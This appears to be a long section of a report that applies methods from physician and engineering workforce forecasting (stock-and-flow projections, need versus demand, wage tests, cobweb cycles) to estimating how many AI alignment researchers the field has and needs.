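The country had 8,801 GPs on average over the period, so the best combination was off by 167 doctors and the worst by 1,311. About 500 people started GP training each year, so the errors ranged from a third of a year's intake to more than two and a half years' intake.

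Errors grew with the horizon, as the researchers expected. The shortest base period gave the smallest errors at every horizon, although they had expected a long one to help by smoothing out unusual years. Most errors were underestimates. GPs were staying in work longer than earlier generations had, and the further back the data went, the more they reflected the old habits. Errors were smaller in the later target years, perhaps because the workforce was changing less by then.

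Nine combinations over 14 years each gave 126 tests, but the tests overlap heavily. Projections for 2010 and 2011 use almost the same data, so they will tend to be wrong together. The ranking of the base periods could differ in a period when doctors' habits were stable or a single unusual year distorted the recent data.

Alignment planners should not expect errors this small. The Dutch test used the actual training intake, which a planner looking ahead does not know unless they also control it. The GP workforce is also large and changes slowly, with each year's new trainees equal to less than 6% of the stock. In the alignment example, the first year's entrants equal 31%. If growth continued at 21% with 10% attrition, fewer than a quarter of the researchers in 2030 would have been in the field in 2025, so the projection would depend mostly on the number of entrants, which the Dutch test took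 as given. Attrition would also be hard to project. The Dutch model's errors came mainly from its estimates of how long doctors stay in work, despite a register of every GP, and alignment planners have no attrition data.

American experience is less encouraging. Forte compared several projections, made between 2005 and 2019, of how many physicians the United States would have in 2020. Each gave a range, and the later estimate of the actual number fell within that range for only half of them. The earlier projections were further off.

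All these figures concern supply, which is easier to project than demand because a planner can count doctors and trainees and knows roughly when people retire. Demand is harder to project because it depends on things like how ill a country's people will be and what they will expect from a doctor. Van Greuningen and colleagues couldn't test the demand side of the Dutch model because they lacked the data.

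### Checking the 2022 projection for alignment

McAleese's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, projected 484 technical FTEs for 2025. McAleese's 2025 list had 620, so the projection was 22% too low. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) corrected that count to 604, which reduces the error to 20%. This is much larger than the Dutch average error of 3% over five years, but most of the shortfall existed before the projection began.

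In 2022 McAleese counted 277 technical researchers and rounded the total to 300. The growth model used a separate table totalling only 237. That table included 50 people from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, while the main count included 80 researchers outside the listed organisations. The table also left out four groups. The fitted curve grows by 28% a year and reaches 484 after three years, so it must have started at about 231.

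If the model had started from 277 and grown at the same rate, it would have projected 581 for 2025, 4% below the corrected count. It would have projected 629, slightly too high, if it had started from the rounded figure of 300. The inconsistent starting figure for 2022 therefore accounts for about 97 of the model's shortfall of 120 people. McAleese could have found this error at the time by comparing the two tables.

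It is tempting to conclude that the growth rate of 28% was nearly right, but McAleese counted different things in the two years. Matching the rows of the 2022 technical list with those of the corrected 2025 list gives this breakdown:

| Group | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations on the 2022 list | 197 | 223 |
| Organisations that opened after 2022 | – | 238 |
| Organisations that existed by 2022 but were not on that year's list | Not counted | 143 |
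| Researchers outside the listed organisations | 80 | No separate category |
| Total | 277 | 604 |

The 143 FTEs in the third row mostly reflect a change in what McAleese counted. They include 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, founded in 2018 according to the 2025 list, and 50 in seven other university groups. These groups may have grown since 2022, but not all of them are new. Another five are at Epoch AI, a research group McAleese had previously treated as entirely non-technical.

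The fourth row has the opposite effect. In 2022 it covered independent researchers, students and people in training programmes, but the 2025 list has only a few entries for individuals. Some of these people have since joined or started organisations. McAleese's 2022 examples included Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, whose organisation, Apollo Research, accounts for 19 of the 238 FTEs at newer organisations.

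Growth was either faster or much slower than 28%, depending on how these two groups are treated. If all 143 FTEs were already at work in 2022, the total for that year should have been 420, and the field grew by 13% a year. This is probably too low, because it includes the 80 unaffiliated researchers in 2022 and almost nobody like them in 2025. Excluding both groups gives growth from 197 to 461, or 33% a year. This is probably too high, because it treats people like Hobbhahn as newcomers. The 28% lies between these two rates, so the check neither confirms nor rules it out.

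The projection for organisations was more clearly wrong. McAleese expected their number to grow by 14% a year, from about 20 in 2022 to 40 in 2029, which implies about ten new ones by 2025. The 2025 list has 29 that opened after 2022. Fifteen of them have three FTEs or fewer, and the less thorough search of 2022 might have missed groups that small. But the four largest, the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Goodfire and Apollo, account for 129 of the 238 new FTEs. The institute alone has 50, and it exists because of a government decision that nobody could have predicted by fitting a curve to the years before 2022.

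The organisations already on the 2022 list grew by only about 4% a year as a group, counting the three that closed in 2024 as losses. Excluding those three, the group grew by about 10% a year. The headcounts behind these rates are all rough guesses. For example, McAleese's figure for OpenAI fell from 20 to 15, while Olson later counted about 200 safety staff there. If the pattern is real, projecting the size of today's organisations would miss most of the field's growth, so a planner would need a separate assumption about new ones.

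Growth at universities is harder still to capture with a list of organisations. In a 2024 comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that academia was growing faster than the new safety organisations. Paper counts are consistent with this. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of safety and ethics research at major AI conferences, found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so the number more than doubled each year on average. At 21% a year, the number of researchers would have grown only 2.6-fold over the same period. The paper counts don't show how many people entered the field, because each researcher may be writing more papers, and many academics may have moved existing work towards safety without making it their main job. The conferences also grew, but safety's share of accepted papers still rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

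McAleese could make the next check much easier to interpret by publishing two totals, one from a fresh search and one that applies the 2025 list's rules only to the organisations on that list and any that have opened since. The difference between the totals would show how much the search had improved, and the second would give a growth rate that a planner could use in the equation.

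## Projecting need: physician forecasts and why they missed

A stock-and-flow model projects how many workers a field will have if its assumptions hold. To judge whether that is too many or too few, planners must also estimate how many the field needs. American planners have estimated the need for doctors since 1933, with poor results. In 1980 an official committee forecast a surplus of 145,000 doctors by 2000. By 2004 another committee was forecasting a shortage of 85,000 by 2020. Their supply forecasts were much more accurate.

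### Need and demand

Suppose 300 people in a town have cataracts bad enough to justify surgery this year, and one eye surgeon can operate on 150 people a year, so the town needs two surgeons. If only 150 people come forward and can pay, the local hospital will hire one. Need is the number of workers that experts judge necessary for a goal, whether or not anyone will pay for them. Demand is the number that employers will hire at a given wage. A planner who trains two surgeons to meet the town's need will leave one without a job unless someone pays for the other 150 operations.

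Demand can also exceed need, for example if surgeons operate on people whose cataracts hardly bother them. Forte stresses that need is a subjective judgment about what standard of health people ought to have, so two expert panels can look at the same data and disagree about how much care is needed.

The gap between need and demand can be large. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) estimated that the United States would have needed about 202,800 more physicians in 2021 if people in underserved communities had obtained care at the same rate as people with better access, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *Physician Shortfall Could be up to 86K in 12 Years*. The AAMC's projected shortage for 2036, which is based mainly on demand, is less than half as large, at up to 86,000.

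### Four ways to estimate how many doctors a country requires

Forecasters have mostly relied on four methods, all of which Roberfroid, Leonard and Stordeur (2009), in *Physician supply forecast*, describe.

To judge need, experts estimate how many people will have each condition, what share of them should see a doctor, and how much of a doctor's time each case takes. Australian planners assumed that one radiation oncologist could treat 250 new patients a year. At that rate, a country that expects 50,000 new cancer cases needs 100 radiation oncologists if its experts think half the patients should have radiotherapy, and 120 if they think 60% should. *Assessing needs-based supply of physicians* discusses how the disease records behind these estimates can mislead, because doctors may record more cases of a disease in places that have more doctors.

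Other forecasters project need from the current use of care. In the late 1970s the federal Bureau of Health Manpower divided the population into 40 groups by age, sex and income, estimated how much each group used 20 kinds of care, and applied those rates to the population expected in 1990. OTA's *Forecasts of Physician Supply and Requirements* (1980), a review by an agency that advised Congress, shows how much the result depended on the period used to set the trend in use. Changes in population alone would raise the number of physicians required from 378,000 in 1975 to 415,000 in 1990. The bureau then assumed that use per head would keep rising as it had between 1968 and 1976, which added 185,000 and brought the total to 600,000, the same as the expected supply. For visits to doctors' offices, however, a trend line that starts in 1971 slopes downwards. The country would therefore have either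 enough doctors in 1990 or 185,000 too many, depending largely on where the trend began. The bureau also assumed that supply and demand were in balance in 1975.

Richard Cooper, a physician who studied the medical workforce, thought health care was too complex to forecast by adding up its parts. Instead, he tracked how the number of doctors had moved with the American economy from 1929 to 2000 and projected both forward. *Global Health Workforce Labor Market Projections for 2030* estimates that, across many countries, a 10% rise in income per head goes with 2.3% more physicians per head a year later. Critics objected that such figures measure how many doctors countries had, which may differ from how many they wanted, and that a correlation does not show that economic growth was the cause.

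The last method is to find a place that seems to do well and copy its staffing. In the 1990s the favourite models were health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that provide care for a fixed fee through a relatively small number of their own doctors. In 1994 Jonathan Weiner applied HMO staffing to the whole country. He raised the figures to allow for differences in age and sex, for poor and uninsured patients, and for care that members obtained elsewhere, then lowered them because HMO doctors saw fewer patients. The net effect of these adjustments was an increase of only 5%, so the forecast depended almost entirely on whether HMOs were the right model. A later study of general physicians found 58 per 100,000 people in Houston and 98 in Philadelphia. Places with many general physicians, such as Miami, had no better death rates or patient satisfaction.

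These methods can give opposite answers for the same specialty in the same year. Roberfroid and colleagues cite a study of ear, nose and throat doctors in the United States, which had 7,006 in 1994. Experts' judgment of need implied that the country required 6,611, leaving a surplus of about 400, while an estimate based on current use of care came to 8,860, a shortage of more than 1,800.

### Three growth rates for family physicians

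Family medicine shows how such differences build up over time. *Excess, Shortage, or Sufficient Physician Workforce* (2005), a one-page article in a journal for family doctors, compared three models that had the number of American family physicians growing by 3.2%, 2.1% and 0.8% a year. The head counts come from a longer study the year before, by Green, Dodoo and colleagues (2004), in *The Physician Workforce of the United States*. (They imply slightly different rates of 3.0%, 2.0% and 0.9%.)

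| Model | Main assumption | 2004 | 2020 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and demand | Training places increase as the economy grows | 93,837 | 150,989 | 3.2% |
| Trend | Present policies and training places continue | 93,837 | 129,081 | 2.1% |
| Need | Each physician cares for 1,200 people | 83,300 | 95,600 | 0.8% |

Green and colleagues estimated need by multiplying the population by 0.341, the share that family physicians then looked after, and dividing by 1,200 patients per physician. Projected need therefore grows only as fast as the population. If they had chosen 1,000 patients per physician, the 2020 figure would have been about 115,000. They based the 1,200 on a new style of practice that they admitted nobody had much experience with.

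The models disagree less than they seem to, because they estimate different things. The two higher figures estimate how many family physicians there will be, and only the lowest estimates how many the country needs. Green and colleagues did not think the gap justified cutting training, and advised family doctors to avoid "over-reacting to the workforce study of the day".

### From shortage to surplus and back

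In 1959 a committee led by Frank Bane advised the Surgeon General that the country would need at least 330,000 physicians by 1975 but would have fewer than 320,000. The committee's report helped persuade the government to subsidise medical schools and admit more foreign-trained doctors, according to *The Physician Workforce* (2008), a review by the federal Health Resources and Services Administration. By 1975 there were 378,000 physicians, and officials had begun to worry about having too many.

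The government set up the Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee (GMENAC) in 1976 to estimate how many physicians the country would need. Panels for each specialty estimated which conditions physicians ought to treat and how much work each involved, then lowered their figures to what they thought realistic. The results depended heavily on how productive the panels believed doctors were. The committee's workbook for general surgeons listed four estimates of how many office patients a surgeon saw in a week, from 43 to 77. Choosing the lowest estimate instead of the highest would have raised the number of surgeons needed for the same office work by 80%.

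GMENAC forecast supply with a stock-and-flow model. It assumed that medical schools would grow for a few years and then stop, that the yearly intake of foreign graduates would rise to 4,100 and stay there, and that a doctor in residency did 35% of a full-time physician's work. Its final report, in September 1980, forecast 70,000 more physicians than the country needed in 1990 and 145,000 more in 2000. *The Expanding Physician Supply and Health Policy*, an account from the time, notes that GMENAC expected the surplus of 145,000 only if nobody intervened early and strongly. GMENAC recommended that medical schools cut enrolment by 10% and that the country restrict the entry of foreign graduates.

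The government reduced general funding for medical schools. Total enrolment in MD-granting schools fell by about 3% between 1983 and 1989 and then recovered. Enrolment in osteopathic schools, which train fully qualified doctors under a separate degree, more than doubled between 1980 and 2000. HRSA also reports that the government unintentionally gave teaching hospitals a stronger financial incentive to take foreign graduates.

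Through the 1990s, forecasters kept predicting a surplus of physicians. California Healthline's *PHYSICIAN SURPLUS* compares four forecasts of the surplus in 2000: 31,000 physicians from Cooper, 73,000 from the federal Bureau of Health Professions, 80,000 from the Council on Graduate Medical Education (COGME), which advises Congress, and 165,000 from Weiner. Cooper thought the surplus too small to justify any change in policy. Weiner's forecast led to a call to close 20 medical schools and sharply reduce specialty training, according to AANS Neurosurgeon's *Adjusted Needs Modeling the Specialty Physician Workforce*. COGME wanted to limit residency places to 110% of the number of American medical graduates.

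Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals much of the cost of training residents. The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 froze the number of Medicare-funded residency places at the 1996 level, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *AAMC updates physician shortage projections*. The surplus forecasts were probably not the only reason, since the law's name suggests that Congress also wanted to save money. Hospitals could still train more residents at their own expense.

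Within a few years the forecasts had reversed. In 2002 Cooper and colleagues warned that the country might be short of as many as 200,000 physicians by 2020, mostly specialists. COGME had forecast in 1994 that there would be 120,000 too many specialists by 2020, but its 2004 draft report forecast a shortage of about 85,000 physicians. COGME now wanted medical schools to admit 15% more students and hospitals to add 3,000 residency places a year.

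HRSA gives three reasons for COGME's reversal. The strictest HMOs had not spread as expected. Medical graduates had heard about the surplus of specialists and moved towards primary care. COGME had also adopted Cooper's view that economic growth would increase demand. The first two reasons describe changes in the world, but the third is a change of method that would have raised the forecast even if nothing else had happened since 1994.

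### Recent forecasts

Every major forecast since then has projected a shortage, but the projected size has varied widely. AHA's *AAMC updates physician shortage projections* (2017) gives an early AAMC figure. The AAMC has revised its projections several times since, and Dill's *The State of the Physician Workforce* (2023) gives the latest range. HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2024) gives federal figures, and Advisory Board's *Which specialties will be hit hardest by the physician shortage* (2026) gives those from the newest edition.

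| Forecaster | Year published | Shortage of physicians | Target year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAMC | 2017 | 40,800–104,900 | 2030 |
| AAMC | 2019 | 46,900–121,900 | 2032 |
| AAMC | 2021 | Up to 124,000 | 2034 |
| AAMC | 2024 | 13,500–86,000 | 2036 |
| HRSA | 2024 | 187,130 | 2037 |
| HRSA | 2026 | 141,160 | 2038 |

In 2024, HRSA projected a US physician shortage more than twice the top of the AAMC's range for that year's projections. The AAMC's range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of its scenarios, so half of them lie outside it. The AAMC's president, David Skorton, warned that the shortage would be larger than projected without new investment in training. The AAMC, which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, is asking for that investment, so its lower projection seems to assume part of what it is requesting.

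A projected shortage is the difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can change it a lot. HRSA's 2024 forecast put physician supply at 949,360 and demand at 1,136,490, a shortage of about 187,000. If demand turned out 5% lower, the shortage would shrink to about 130,000. HRSA's next edition lowered the projected shortage by about 46,000.

### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecast | Target year | Forecast figure | Outcome |
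|---|---|---|---|
| Supply (Bane, 1959) | 1975 | 313,000–318,000 | 378,000 |
| Supply (GMENAC, 1980) | 2000 | 643,000 | 674,000 |
| Supply (COGME, 1994) | 2000 | 550,000 | 574,000 |
| Surplus (GMENAC, 1980) | 2000 | 145,000 | No agreed measure |
| Surplus (Weiner, 1994) | 2000 | 165,000 | No agreed measure |
| Shortage (Cooper, 2002) | 2020 | Up to 200,000 | About 37,100 by the AAMC's estimate |
| Shortage (COGME, 2004) | 2020 | 85,000 | About 37,100 by the AAMC's estimate |

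GMENAC and COGME defined "physician" differently, so Green and colleagues compared each supply forecast with a count that used that forecast's definition. Both forecasts were less than 5% too low, which is impressive for GMENAC's 20-year forecast. Forte found that half of the ranges later forecasters gave for 2020 contained the actual supply.

The surpluses are much harder to check, because nobody can count how many physicians a country needs. GMENAC's figures imply that the country needed about 498,000 in 2000. Green and colleagues instead applied GMENAC's ratios to the physician supply in 2004. GMENAC had judged one physician enough for about 523 people, and the country had one for every 376. By that standard it had 39% more physicians than it needed in 2004, the year COGME drafted its warning of a shortage.

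GMENAC may have been right about what good care required. But a planner deciding how many people to train wants to know whether they will find work, and a surplus measured against need does not show whether they will.

The 37,100 for the last two rows is the shortage that AAMC analysts used as the starting point for their 2021 projections. They called it conservative because most specialties had no estimate. The true shortage could be a good deal higher, and 85,000 may not have been far off, but 200,000 looks much less likely.

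### Where the errors came from

Weiner's forecast missed mostly because it misjudged how care would be organised. It assumed that managed care, the kind of insurance that HMOs offer, would cover 40 to 65% of people. The strictest HMOs grew more slowly than expected, partly because patients wanted a wider choice of doctors. In 2004, Weiner found that three prepaid group practices still managed with about 25% fewer primary care physicians and 32% fewer specialists per head than the country as a whole. HMOs could run on fewer doctors, as Weiner had thought, but the rest of the country did not copy them as the forecast had expected.

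Economic growth probably explains part of GMENAC's error. The committee allowed for a growing and ageing population but not for patients wanting more care as they became richer. If income per head rises by 2% a year for 20 years, and demand for physicians per head rises by the international figure of 2.3% for every 10% rise in income, that demand will grow by about 10% over the period. This would have added nearly 50,000 physicians to GMENAC's requirement for 2000, a third of the projected surplus. The estimate is rough, because the relationship may not hold over so long a period.

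Doctors have also been working less. Those under 36 worked 10% fewer hours in 2002 than in 1985. If every doctor had cut back that much, the loss would have equaled about 67,000 full-time physicians, less than half the surplus GMENAC projected. The true loss was smaller, since doctors aged 46 to 55 seem to have worked more. In 2008, HRSA projected that the number of physicians would grow by 16% between 2005 and 2020 but their total hours by only 13%. It expected more physicians to be women or near retirement, and both groups worked shorter hours on average.

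Foreign graduates, by contrast, made supply larger than GMENAC expected. The committee assumed 4,100 a year, but by the 2000s more than 5,000 were entering American residencies each year. If the number had been 5,000 from the mid-1980s, about 15,000 more would have arrived by 2000 than it assumed, which is half of GMENAC's undercount. OTA had warned in 1980 that federal forecasts might be missing the growing number of Americans who studied medicine abroad. Belgian planners made a similar mistake. They restricted the number of medical trainees and allowed for 100 foreign doctors a year, but visas for foreign physicians reached 430 in 2007. Roberfroid and colleagues think the restriction contributed to the increase by leaving hospitals short of junior staff.

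If forecasts of physician shortages are too high, the most likely reason is that other clinicians can do some of the work. Nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can treat many patients themselves, numbered about 92,000 in primary care in 2004. By 2024 there were 374,970, more than the country's primary care physicians, according to HRSA's *State of the Primary Care Workforce 2025* (2025). Forecasters who study one profession at a time can easily miss this growth. AAMC Research and Action Institute analysts point out that HRSA projects a shortage of 68,020 primary care physicians in 2036 alongside a surplus of 74,770 nurse practitioners and 13,190 physician associates. If these clinicians could replace physicians one for one, primary care would have a surplus of about 20,000 clinicians. They can't do everything a physician does, but even partial substitution would remove much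 of the shortage.

Some of these errors cancelled out. GMENAC underestimated the number of doctors, but those doctors worked shorter hours than their predecessors. Correcting only one of the two mistakes could have made the forecast less accurate.

### Can anyone score a forecast that changes policy?

A forecaster whose predicted surplus never appears can always say the warning prevented it, and sometimes this is true. The Bane committee's forecast of the 1975 physician supply was about 60,000 too low, but the government had expanded medical schools partly because of that forecast. COGME's forecast of too many specialists probably discouraged some graduates from entering those specialties.

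This defence doesn't work for GMENAC's forecast. GMENAC predicted a surplus assuming a supply of 643,000 physicians, and the country ended up with more than that, so policy did not prevent the surplus by limiting supply. The 1997 cap couldn't have made much difference by 2000 either, since residency takes at least three years. If no surplus appeared, GMENAC's estimate of the number of physicians required must have been too low, at least as a guide to demand. The defence may still apply to Cooper's forecast. The shortage in 2020 may have been smaller than the predicted 200,000 because Cooper was wrong, or because schools, hospitals and nurse practitioners responded to the warning.

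Rerunning a forecast with the policy the government actually adopted is a fairer test than comparing its final number with what happened. The Dutch researchers did this when they used the real training intake. Checking each assumption separately is also fairer. For example, Weiner's assumption about managed care can be judged wrong whatever Congress did, because no forecast changed how many patients disliked HMOs.

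Forecasters could help by saying in advance what a surplus would look like. Roberfroid and colleagues list signs such as falling incomes, fewer patients per doctor, and doctors with too little work to keep up their skills. None is conclusive, since incomes, for example, can also fall because an insurer cuts the fees it pays. But if a forecaster had predicted in 1980 that doctors would be short of work by 2000, others could have checked the prediction.

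### Trying the methods on alignment

Estimating the need for alignment researchers by expert judgment requires a substitute for patients. The closest equivalent is a list of tasks, and for some tasks the calculation is much like the one for radiation oncologists. If 30 new frontier models come out in a year and a thorough safety test of each takes four researchers three months, the testing needs 30 full-time equivalents, or 60 if each test takes twice as long. An organisation that has tested a few models will have a fair idea of how long a test takes.

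For most alignment research, such as finding a reliable way to detect deception in a model, nobody knows how many years of work it would take or whether any number of researchers would be enough. Even for a surgeon's weekly office visits, which are easy to count, the estimates in GMENAC's workbook differed by 80%. If experts were asked how many people alignment needs, their answers would mostly reflect how important they think the problem is, and many of them would benefit from a high number. Roberfroid and colleagues noticed that most published forecasts for a medical specialty came from its own members. One group projected a surplus of paediatricians and suggested that they expand their services or start treating young adults.

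A planner could assume that the share of AI company staff who work on safety will stay the same. Olson counted 373 such people at four companies, or 3.4% of their employees. If the companies doubled in size, they would employ about 750, or 170 if the planner started from McAleese's narrower count of 85. This method is worthless for estimating need, because it assumes that companies already employ the right number of safety researchers, which is disputed. It is more useful for projecting demand, especially if the planner also asks employers how many people they intend to hire. Fellowships take less than a year, so a funder needs to look only a year or two ahead, which leaves little time for the trend to change.

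Projecting from an economic trend would mean relating the number of alignment researchers to something like the revenue of AI companies. Cooper had seven decades of data on doctors, while alignment has about 15 years of data, and most of the head counts are guesses. The forecast would depend almost entirely on the assumed relationship. If revenue grew tenfold, a field of 600 would reach 6,000 by growing in proportion, but only about 1,000 if its size followed revenue as weakly as the number of doctors follows national income. The number of researchers at nonprofits may not follow revenue at all, because their jobs depend on a few donors.

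Comparison with a well-supplied region is the least promising forecasting method for alignment research. The equivalent would be to copy the staffing of an AI developer whose models are known to be safe, and no developer can show that yet. Aviation and nuclear power have accident records that show whether their safety work succeeds, but most of their safety staff apply established methods, while alignment researchers are still looking for methods that work.

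That leaves two methods worth using. Planners can project demand by carrying current hiring forward for a year or two, and they can use expert judgment to estimate need for tasks that can be counted and timed. Even for those tasks, they have to guess how much each researcher will get done, and AI tools are already changing that amount.

For open-ended research, a planner may still want to ask experts how many people the field needs, but should be wary of calculating a shortage from their answers. If the field has 600 to 1,000 researchers and the experts' estimates run from 800 to 1,600, the result could be anything from a surplus of 200 to a shortage of 1,000.

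## Shortages and hiring cycles among engineers

Medical planners have mostly asked how many doctors a country should have. Economists who study engineers usually ask the narrower question of whether employers can fill the jobs they offer, and they use pay to judge this. Their approach suits alignment research because alignment researchers, like engineers, mostly train in a few years or less and work for employers whose plans can change within months.

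### What economists mean by a shortage

Suppose a company wants ten engineers at $80,000 a year and finds only six. If it offers $95,000, more engineers will apply, and the company may want only eight at that salary. At some level of pay, the number of engineers willing to take the job matches the number the company wants to hire. There is a shortage while pay is below that level. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, described a shortage in terms of unfilled vacancies, with firms wanting more workers than they can find at the wage they currently pay.

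Employers often use the word "shortage" more loosely. *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* (Alchian, Arrow and Capron, 1958), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines whether the country was short of either group and in what sense it could be. A blog post, *Edmund Phelps on economic growth and skill shortages*, quotes Alchian and Arrow's example of the "servant shortage" of the Second World War. Households could still hire servants at the higher wage, but many no longer wanted to pay it. Similarly, a company that cannot find engineers at $80,000 when its rivals pay $95,000 is offering too little.

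David Blank and George Stigler proposed a way to tell whether engineers are in short supply in their 1957 book *The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel*. If employers want more engineers at recent pay and the supply does not keep up, they will bid against one another, and engineers' pay will rise faster than other people's. A 15% rise for engineers probably indicates a shortage if other graduates got 3%, but not if they got 14%.

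By this test, most of the shortages that American employers and officials have complained about were not shortages. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 made Americans fear they were falling behind in technology. Kuehn and Salzman (2018), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, note that Blank and Stigler around that time, and other economists after them, found little evidence of a shortage of engineers in the data on wages, employment and graduates. More recent claims also fail the test. In 2011 a council of business leaders advising President Obama called for 10,000 more engineering graduates a year, according to Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn (2018), in *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*. But the median pay of civil, industrial and mechanical engineers, after inflation, did not rise between 2011 and 2014. Among the main fields, only petroleum engineers' pay rose sharply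 over the decade.

The wage test can miss a shortage. Where a government or university sets pay by a fixed scale, a shortage leaves posts empty without raising wages. Employers may also respond by accepting weaker candidates. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, a chapter on forecasting the supply of scientists, points out that this can lower the chance of a breakthrough and increase the need for supervision. If an alignment laboratory hired less able researchers at the old salary, the wage test would show no shortage, even though the laboratory lacked researchers of the quality it wanted.

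### Shortages that last for years

Arrow and Capron (1959) argued in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* that a shortage can last even if higher pay would end it, because pay takes time to adjust and demand may keep growing in the meantime. They called this a dynamic shortage. Freeman and Salzman (2018), in *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"*, give the American space programme as an example of the kind of rapid rise in demand that Arrow and Capron had in mind.

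Arrow's paper of the year before contains the mathematics. It covers many related occupations at once, but the idea is easier to see with one. Call the shortage X, the number of posts that employers cannot fill at current pay p. Pay rises in proportion to the shortage:

dp/dt = k × X

Here k is the speed at which employers raise pay. Meanwhile the shortage changes for two reasons:

dX/dt = e − m × k × X

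Growing demand adds e vacancies a year, and each unit of extra pay removes m of them, partly by attracting workers and partly by discouraging employers from hiring. The shortage, X, stops changing when rising pay removes vacancies as fast as demand adds them. If pay rises by k a year for each vacancy, this happens at X = e / (m × k), and pay then rises by e / m a year.

Suppose demand grows by 20 posts a year, each extra $1,000 of pay reduces the shortage by two posts, and employers raise pay by $500 a year for every unfilled post. The shortage grows from zero and levels off at 20 posts. Pay then rises by $10,000 a year, just enough to offset the growth in demand, but stays about $10,000 below the level that would fill every post. If employers reacted twice as fast, the shortage would level off at 10 posts, but pay would still rise by $10,000 a year.

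A planner who sees pay rising steadily therefore also needs a count of vacancies to tell how large the shortage is. Training more people also helps in this model. If programmes added ten people a year to the supply, the lasting shortage would fall to 10 posts and the yearly rise in pay to $5,000.

Once demand stops growing, the shortage in this example falls by nearly two thirds a year, from 20 posts to about seven and then three. If training takes four years, people who chose it at the height of the shortage will finish when the shortage is almost gone.

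In Arrow's model with several occupations, a shortage in one raises pay in all of them, even those where demand has not grown, if employers can use one kind of worker in place of another or workers can move between occupations. AI companies could therefore raise the pay of alignment researchers just by hiring more machine-learning engineers. That increase would reflect competition for people with AI skills and might not indicate how much demand there is for alignment work.

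### A shortfall without any demand

In the late 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF) forecast that the United States would be short 675,000 science and engineering graduates by 2006. The number of 22-year-olds was about to fall because the baby boom had ended, and the NSF's policy analysts assumed that roughly the same share of them would take degrees in these subjects each year. The analysts then added up how far the number of graduates would fall below the mid-1980s level each year and called the total a shortfall.

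The calculation contained no estimate of how many graduates employers would hire. Suppose a country has been producing 200,000 graduates a year and the number falls to 170,000 for ten years. The NSF's method gives a shortfall of 300,000 over the decade, even if employers want only 150,000 a year and the country therefore has 200,000 graduates too many. The assumption about the share was also weak, because students choose subjects partly for the job prospects.

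The alarm spread well beyond the NSF. The National Academies list an April 1990 *Science* article by Richard Atkinson, a former NSF director, subtitled "A National crisis in the making". The crisis never came. Instead, defence spending fell after the Cold War, and many new scientists and engineers struggled to find jobs in their fields in the early 1990s. Eric Weinstein later analysed how company leaders and officials, including some at the NSF, had misused the data on supply and demand. Freeman and Salzman record that the head of the NSF eventually apologised.

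GMENAC's forecast for physicians included an estimate of requirements, although the estimate was wrong, while the NSF's method had none. Planners in alignment may be tempted to use the NSF's method because trainees are easier to count than jobs. If fellowships shrank by 300 places next year, a planner could describe the field as 300 researchers short, but the size of any shortage would depend on how many of those 300 employers would have hired. A false alarm can also do lasting damage if it draws too many people into the field. Lynn and colleagues point out that a large oversupply wastes the time of able young people and may discourage later students, which can produce a real shortage.

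### How a shortage turns into a glut

Because engineers take years to train, a single rise in demand can cause alternating shortages and surpluses. Economists call this the cobweb cycle, after the shape it traces on a graph of supply and demand. *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (Freeman, 1976) applied the idea to American engineers, using data on people with engineering degrees.

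The National Academy of Engineering's *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* (2018) explains the cycle with Freeman's example of NASA, the space agency founded in 1958. NASA needed engineers at once, but a new student would take four years to qualify. The supply was fixed, apart from a few people who might put off retirement or come back early from leave, so pay jumped and employers complained of a shortage. The high pay drew more students into engineering. When they graduated four years later, there were more of them than employers would hire at that pay, so pay fell and people spoke of a glut. Enrolment dropped, and four years after that engineers were scarce again.

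A small example shows how the swings develop. Let N be the number of new engineers in each training period, and measure pay in thousands of dollars:

pay = 236 − N

N = 20 + 0.8 × the pay one training period earlier

The first equation means that each extra engineer lowers pay by one. The second means that each extra thousand dollars of pay attracts 0.8 more students, who arrive one training period later. Starting with 100 new engineers:

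| Training period | New engineers | Pay ($000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 136 |
| 1 | 129 | 107 |
| 2 | 106 | 130 |
| 3 | 124 | 112 |
| 4 | 109 | 127 |
| Eventually | 116 | 120 |

Pay settles at 120 because only that level attracts as many engineers as employers will hire at that pay. It starts 16 above that level, then falls to about 13 below it, then rises to about 10 above it. Each swing is 0.8 times the size of the one before.

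The size of the swings depends on how far one more engineer lowers pay and how many more students a rise in pay attracts. Multiplying these two responses gives the size of each swing relative to the one before. If the product is less than one, as here, the swings shrink. If it is exactly one, they continue forever at the same size, and if it is more than one, they grow. For example, if students responded more strongly, with N = −28 + 1.2 × the earlier pay, the market would still balance at a pay of 120, but pay starting at 136 would move to 101, then 143, then 92. In reality the swings would stop growing at some point, for instance when hardly anyone enrolled.

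Engineers' pay falls sharply when employers have no use for more engineers at the old salary, and rises sharply when employers cannot find anyone else to do the work. Kuehn and Salzman say engineering is prone to cobweb cycles because of this lack of substitutes and the time it takes to train engineers. Students respond strongly to changes in pay when they can easily choose another subject.

### What a longer lag changes

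In the example above, a longer training period makes the swings slower but no larger. They take about ten training periods to shrink to a tenth of their original size, which is 40 years for a four-year degree and five years for a six-month fellowship.

The example is limited because pay depends only on the newest engineers. In most fields, employers can also hire existing workers, and students choose every year. A long lag does real harm because several classes may then commit to the field before the first one graduates.

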